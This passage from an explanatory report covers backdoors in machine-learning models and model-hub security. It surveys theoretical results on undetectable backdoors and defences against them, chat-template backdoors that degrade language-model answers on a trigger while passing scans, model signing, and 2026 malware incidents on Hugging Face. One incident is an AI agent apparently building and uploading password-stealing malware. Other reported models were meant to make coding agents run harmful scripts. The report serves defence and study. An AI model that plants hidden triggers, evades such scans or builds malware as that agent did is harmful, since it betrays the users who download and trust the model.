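| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Inputs and outputs | Any classifier or model that predicts a number | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Everything in the model | Two kinds of network with one random hidden layer | Lattice problems or planted clique are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Everything in the model | Neural networks that every publisher obfuscates | One-way functions and strong obfuscation exist |
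| Bogdanov and colleagues | Everything in the model, with unlimited computing | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from using it |

Bogdanov and colleagues also mention two other 2026 papers on more practical image classifiers. One proves that its backdoor is undetectable to testers with limited computing power. The other gives experimental evidence that its backdoor survives several defences.

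### Catching a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't clear a model in advance may still be able to recognise a trigger in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary classifier and the distribution its inputs come from.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes a second classifier that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the first on no more than a small share *ε* of all inputs.
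4. The defender receives either the first classifier with a random input or the second with the trigger, and has to say which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can reduce the chance of failure to roughly a constant times *d* × *ε*, or to 50% by guessing, whichever is lower. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination.

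A rarer backdoor is easier to catch in this game, even though random sampling is less likely to find its odd outputs. The defender trains new classifiers on small samples of the suspect model's answers, then has them vote on the questionable input. Small samples seldom include a rare exception, so the new classifiers tend to give the normal answer. If most of them disagree with the suspect model, the defender raises the alarm.

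The general version of this defence takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any family of classifiers that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. They also proved that if one-way functions and the strong kind of obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for the family of all logic circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions, no efficient defence can work for every neural network.

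Decision trees are an easy case. A decision tree runs yes-or-no checks on an input until it reaches an answer. Suppose the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, each tree has at most 1,000 end points, and the backdoor affects no more than one input in 2⁶⁰. To single out so few inputs, the original tree and the backdoored one must run at least 60 checks between them on the trigger, so one of them runs 30 or more. Fewer than one random input in a million needs that many checks in a tree with no backdoor. A defender who flags every input that needs 30 or more checks will therefore catch nearly every trigger, with almost no false alarms.

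These positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues note that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily make an undetectable backdoor. Real attackers do choose their triggers, as Chou and colleagues chose the eyeglasses, so the guarantees don't apply to them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods remove any backdoor a model may have without first detecting one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares using them to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

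The idea is older than the problem. Suppose a program adds whole numbers on a scale that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. A user who wants *x* + *y* can pick a random number *u* and use

*x* + *y* = (*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

The program works out each bracket and then adds the results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with a new *u* each time, the most common result has about a 99% chance of being correct. The program's answer to the original question may be wrong every time, but the user never relies on it.

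Goldwasser and colleagues adapted this to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. The user picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, runs the model on those two, and uses the results to calculate what the answer for the suspicious input would be if the function were linear. Repeating this and taking the median protects against occasional bad answers. The method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input values.

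The basic method magnifies small errors. To give a final answer within *δ* of the target, it needs a model accurate to within *δ*/(20*n*) on most inputs, where *n* is the number of input values. With 100 values, the model must be 2,000 times as precise as the final answer. Other proofs cover polynomials and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

The method requires a model that is accurate on average, which the user can confirm by running the utility check on random samples. Its only other assumption is about the data, not the model, so a dishonest publisher can't violate it.

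The assumption is demanding because the proofs for linear functions require inputs spread evenly over a region and correct answers that follow a simple pattern. If the answers follow no pattern, Goldwasser and colleagues show that cleaning a model with black-box access is no easier than training a new one. Nobody has shown that photographs of faces or ordinary prose have a suitable pattern, and a generator has no single correct output to recover. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and leave the search for broader classes of data open.

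The 2022 paper proposed a simpler defense, which averages the model's answers to several copies of an input, each with different random noise added. It works only if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can also corrupt the answers to all the nearby inputs, so averaging them doesn't help.

### From the theorems to a real download

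The theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist in certain models, but not that attackers build them. Many of the backdoors described earlier left traces, such as a faint copy of the trigger in a diffusion model's noise estimates, or training examples that a language model had memorised. The proofs don't rule out detecting those traces. A detector that finds most backdoors made by careless attackers is worth running, even though a clean result can't prove that a model has no backdoor.

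The practical risk also depends on whether the user has access to the weights. The black-box theorem covers every classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues think their method is simple enough that it might work in practice. A customer who can use a classifier only through a company's website is therefore in the weakest position. Someone who downloads the weights can at least look for signs this method may leave.

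Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a backdoor like the one in their impossibility proof, but an attacker isn't limited to ordinary training.

None of these white-box theorems shows that an undetectable backdoor can exist in the ordinary diffusion models or unobfuscated language models that people download, and none provides a test that could prove such a model has no backdoor.

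A publisher could instead prove how it trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that let a trainer convince a client that it followed an agreed procedure. The trainer would have to do considerably more work than training alone requires and show that it drew its random numbers fairly. These methods suit a client who specifies the procedure and only lacks the computers to run it. A hub user usually gets a model trained by the publisher's own procedure, and even a valid proof that the publisher followed it wouldn't show that the training data were clean.

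## What do model hubs check, and what has been found on them?

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for code that could attack the computer of anyone who loads the model. The scanners do not test how the weights behave, so a user cannot rely on these scans to rule out a backdoor.

### Scans for malicious code

Hugging Face scans a repository's files with the antivirus program ClamAV whenever the publisher changes the repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Cisco provides this service, using an updated version of ClamAV adapted to AI files. If ClamAV flags a file as unsafe, the hub warns users. A missing warning does not mean that a file passed, because a file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

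ClamAV does not cover attacks through pickle, the older weight format that can contain code. Hugging Face checks for those attacks with a second scan, which doesn't run the pickle file but lists the outside functions it would call and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, an older page that still calls safetensors an experiment, describes the scan as "not 100% foolproof".

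Hugging Face also displays results from other companies' scanners. Code in a model file is often harmless, so JFrog's scanner analyses what the code would do before raising an alarm, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. Hugging Face's page of the same title on Protect AI lists attacks through pickle and through Keras, a machine-learning framework. VirusTotal (2025) added its results in October 2025. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog's own product does not, and the reverse also happens.

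All these scanners look for something they can recognise, such as known malware or an instruction to run a command. The face generator with the eyeglasses trigger contains neither. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article for the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Patel describe backdoors of this kind as nearly invisible to tools that examine files without running them. To test each model's behaviour, a hub would have to run it on chosen inputs and decide which outputs were wrong.

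### Formats that cannot run code

Safetensors, a weight format that stores no code, passed an outside security audit, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. But anyone can convert a backdoored model from pickle to safetensors, and the backdoor stays in the weights.

The rest of a download can be harmful even if the weight file is safe. People who run language models on their own computers often use a format called GGUF, which packs the weights, settings and a chat template into one file. The template is a small program that runs before every reply and arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. It can add instructions that the user never sees. Models in the safetensors format come with the same kind of template in a separate file.

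Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested backdoors that exist only in the chat template. Across 18 language models, the trigger cut the accuracy of factual answers from 90% to 15% on average, while answers to ordinary questions got no measurably worse. A benchmark would therefore have missed these backdoors, as it misses those in the weights. The researchers uploaded several of the altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. Their published screenshot of one shows that it completed the hub's security scan without a warning. Fogel and colleagues do not blame any particular scanner, because none was built to judge templates.

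However, a template is text that the user can read, unlike the model's weights. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing it line by line with the original publisher's template, which would make an added condition stand out. The comparison requires a trustworthy original, and it produces false alarms because many companies change templates for good reasons. It is safer to read the template from the downloaded file, because *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) reported that Hugging Face's website displayed the template from only one file in a repository, even when the repository had several.

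### What a signature establishes

A digital signature lets a user check who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a procedure that works like this:

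1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and the configuration.
2. The publisher puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have.
3. The user checks the signature with the matching public key, which anyone can have.
4. The user computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

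The model passes only if

the signature is valid, and hash(file *i*) = listed hash *i* for every file *i*

A signature is better evidence than a hash on the model's web page. An intruder who took over the hub could replace both a file and its hash, but could not sign the replacement without the publisher's private key. Hugging Face blamed a July 2026 intrusion on an autonomous AI agent. The company said it had seen no evidence that the attacker tampered with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Users who verified publishers' signatures would not have had to rely on that assurance.

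Signing a model protects users from a malicious hub altering it only if they check the signature and know whose signature to expect, because an impostor can sign a model with their own key. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group hosted by the standards body OASIS Open, describes this risk as "completely eliminated", which is true only under those conditions.

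The Coalition recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because a dishonest employee could tamper with it before publication. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically during upload. This is convenient for publishers, but a signature made at upload can't reveal earlier changes to the model.

Google (2025) argues that signing and checking a model at every stage guarantees that each user can trust it, provided the computers used for training are trustworthy. The guarantee also depends on an honest publisher. A signature confirms that the user has received the model the publisher signed, but it is computed from a hash of the weight file, so a model that was backdoored before signing passes the check too.

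An attacker might also steal an honest publisher's identity. Sigstore, a signing service that the OpenSSF standard supports, can issue short-lived certificates based on a person's online login. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that someone who compromised the login could obtain a certificate without permission. Sigstore records certificates in a public log, which the real owner must check to discover the misuse.

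Some hubs already display signatures. NVIDIA puts a "Signed Models" badge on signed models in its NGC catalogue and explains how to verify them with OpenSSF's tools. Hugging Face lets publishers sign each change to a repository. According to its documentation, a signature guarantees where a file came from but not that the file is safe.

### What investigators found in 2026

The security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models, all in the GGUF format, from two attackers. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the following day. There may be fewer victims than the 2,400 in the title, because one person can download a model several times.

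The larger campaign's models carried a program that gives an outsider control of a Windows computer. The other attacker's models were meant to make coding agents download and run a harmful script. Because antivirus programs may miss the Windows program, Düzgün advises anyone who downloaded one of the models to check their files with a tool made for GGUF.

The scan found five malicious models among 3,273,389, or about one in 655,000. This count would not include malicious models that were taken down before the day of the scan or whose files contained nothing the scan could recognise. The five averaged 486 downloads each, more than most models on the hub, which have fewer than 200 by theCUBE Research's count.

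These were malicious files and templates. In one campaign, harmful instructions in the template appeared only after the user typed a particular phrase, so the download behaved much like a backdoored model. Düzgün's tool can remove such instructions by rebuilding the file with a clean template and the same weights, but it would also preserve any backdoor trained into those weights.

JFrog reported another case on 24 November. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's findings, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an account published what looked like a small version of the language model Llama, but the repository contained a program for stealing passwords and keys and no real model. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and uploaded the repository. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran a test that set off the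 program and exposed the agent's own keys.

Five hours later, the same account posted a second fake model under a new name, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims. ThreatRoundup notes that recent versions of PyTorch block one of the methods by default, but another works whenever the user lets the repository's own code run.

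Testing the quality of their output would have exposed both fakes, since neither could generate anything, but the malicious program runs while the user is loading the model. A user therefore needs to check the files before loading the model to test it.

Other attackers use the hub without pretending to offer a model. *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 3,501 pages on Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small applications, advertised fake game cheats. One installer contained a program that steals data from Windows computers. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes an attacker who distributed malware through Hugging Face and stored stolen data in private datasets there.

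### Why these finds cannot count backdoored weights

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an attacker training a backdoor into a model's weights. This gives almost no indication of how common such backdoors are, because the investigators looked for malicious files, code and templates. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a large survey of GGUF templates, explicitly excluded threats from weights and training data.

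If one model in 10,000 had a backdoor in its weights, the illustrative rate used earlier, the repositories that Düzgün scanned would have contained about 327 such models. The scan would still have found five malicious models if those models' files and templates were otherwise clean.

Hugging Face hosts some backdoored weights. Microsoft's team got two of its test models there, though those two were probably made for research. To confirm a real attack, an investigator would have to find a working trigger and then show that the publisher planted it. The second step could be difficult because poisoned data or an accidental shortcut could also explain the trigger. Any list of confirmed attacks would therefore omit backdoors that were missed and suspicious outputs that nobody can explain.

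### Who is responsible for checking?

In June 2025, Pillar Security, the company where Fogel works, reported the problem with chat templates to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running language models on a personal computer. Hugging Face asked for more information and replied a week after the first message. It considered the behaviour a matter of how its website displayed templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio replied on the day it received the report, saying that users were responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones.

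Fogel criticises both companies for replying as if the problem were not their responsibility. Neither company had committed to a fix when Fogel and colleagues published their paper in 2026.

Hugging Face reasonably argues that a template with unusual instructions can be legitimate, and a hub that blocked every custom template would block many useful models. But only Hugging Face can change what its website shows, and a user who reads the wrong template there may be more confident than one who reads none. A hub could also scan templates for suspicious combinations of instructions. Fogel and colleagues believe such a scanner would have caught both altered files in their evaluation, although an attacker who expected it might evade it.

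The case for hubs running a backdoor detector on every model's weights is weaker. At the 5% false-alarm rate used earlier, a scan of Düzgün's 3.27 million repositories would wrongly flag about 164,000 clean models. Hugging Face would have to investigate them all, or put warnings on so many clean models that users would learn to ignore the warnings. A hub could more easily scan the small share of models that receive nearly all the downloads, where each correct detection would protect the most people.

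Content rules are unlikely to catch backdoored models either. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in October 2026 the company removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, while others with similar descriptions stayed online. A backdoored model would be harder to identify from its description, because the publisher of a backdoored face generator would describe it as an ordinary face generator.

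Hugging Face tells users that they are responsible for checking whether a pickle file is safe. In an announcement with the security company Wiz, Hugging Face also advises them to know who published a model, check for signed changes, use safetensors, avoid pickle in live systems and test models away from those systems.

The Coalition for Secure AI divides the work differently, asking publishers to sign their models and hubs to verify the signatures before anyone downloads the files. It asks users to decide which signers they trust, then verify the signature after downloading and, ideally, again just before loading the model. It still leaves users responsible for ensuring that any system they build with the model meets the required standards.

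Most of this industry guidance is practical even for a small company. A design studio that accepted only safetensors files and refused to run a repository's own code would have been safe from JFrog's fake models. But the studio could follow every recommendation about formats and signatures and still accept a face generator with a backdoor in its weights.

### Using a model's history as evidence

A user who cannot test a model for every possible trigger can still reduce the number of people who had a chance to plant one. A model's provenance is the record of who made it, what they made it from, and who has changed it since.

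The simplest precaution is to download a model from its original publisher. This is not always possible for models in the GGUF format, because large developers usually release full-size weights and leave others to make the smaller files that people run at home. Those files store each weight less precisely, a process called quantisation, so their hashes differ from the originals' and the original publisher's signature does not cover them. Whoever made the smaller version can sign it, but the user then has to trust that person as well. A user with enough computing power can avoid relying on someone else's version by downloading the original and quantising it themselves.

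A repository's popularity doesn't establish where it came from, because attackers can fake the numbers that most of the Hugging Face users interviewed by Jiang and colleagues took as a sign of trust. Claw Times reports that the security firm HiddenLayer examined a repository impersonating OpenAI and found that most of the 667 accounts that had liked it appeared to be automatically generated. Its 244,000 downloads may have been inflated too.

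Besides file hashes, a signed record can include statements about how a publisher trained a model and how well it scored on a test, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. If investigators later discover that a dataset was poisoned, users can search these records for models trained on it. But a signature only shows who made a statement, not whether it is true. A signed benchmark score also measures performance only on clean inputs, so it can miss a backdoor, as any other utility check can.

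The value of each kind of evidence therefore depends on the publisher's honesty:

| Evidence | If the publisher is honest | If the publisher is the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Download from the original publisher | Nobody who copied or converted the model can have added a backdoor | The user gets the model directly from the attacker |
| Verified signature | Nobody has changed the files since the publisher signed them | The files are the ones the attacker signed |
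| Matching hash from an independent source | The user has the same file as everyone else | Everyone has the same backdoor |
| Documented training history | Users can trace the data and earlier models behind this one | The history may be false |

When the publisher is the attacker, a signature can still help after someone discovers the backdoor. It ties the model to the signer's identity, so the publisher cannot easily blame the hub or claim that someone else altered the file. Other users can compare hashes to check whether they have the same model. The Coalition expects people to stop trusting a signer who makes false claims, which gives publishers a reason to be honest.

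A large company that could lose customers has a much stronger incentive to avoid publishing a backdoored model than someone who can just open a new account. The account in JFrog's case changed its name within hours. A user choosing between two models with equally good scores therefore has reason to prefer the one whose publisher would suffer if a backdoor were discovered, though even that publisher could distribute one unknowingly.
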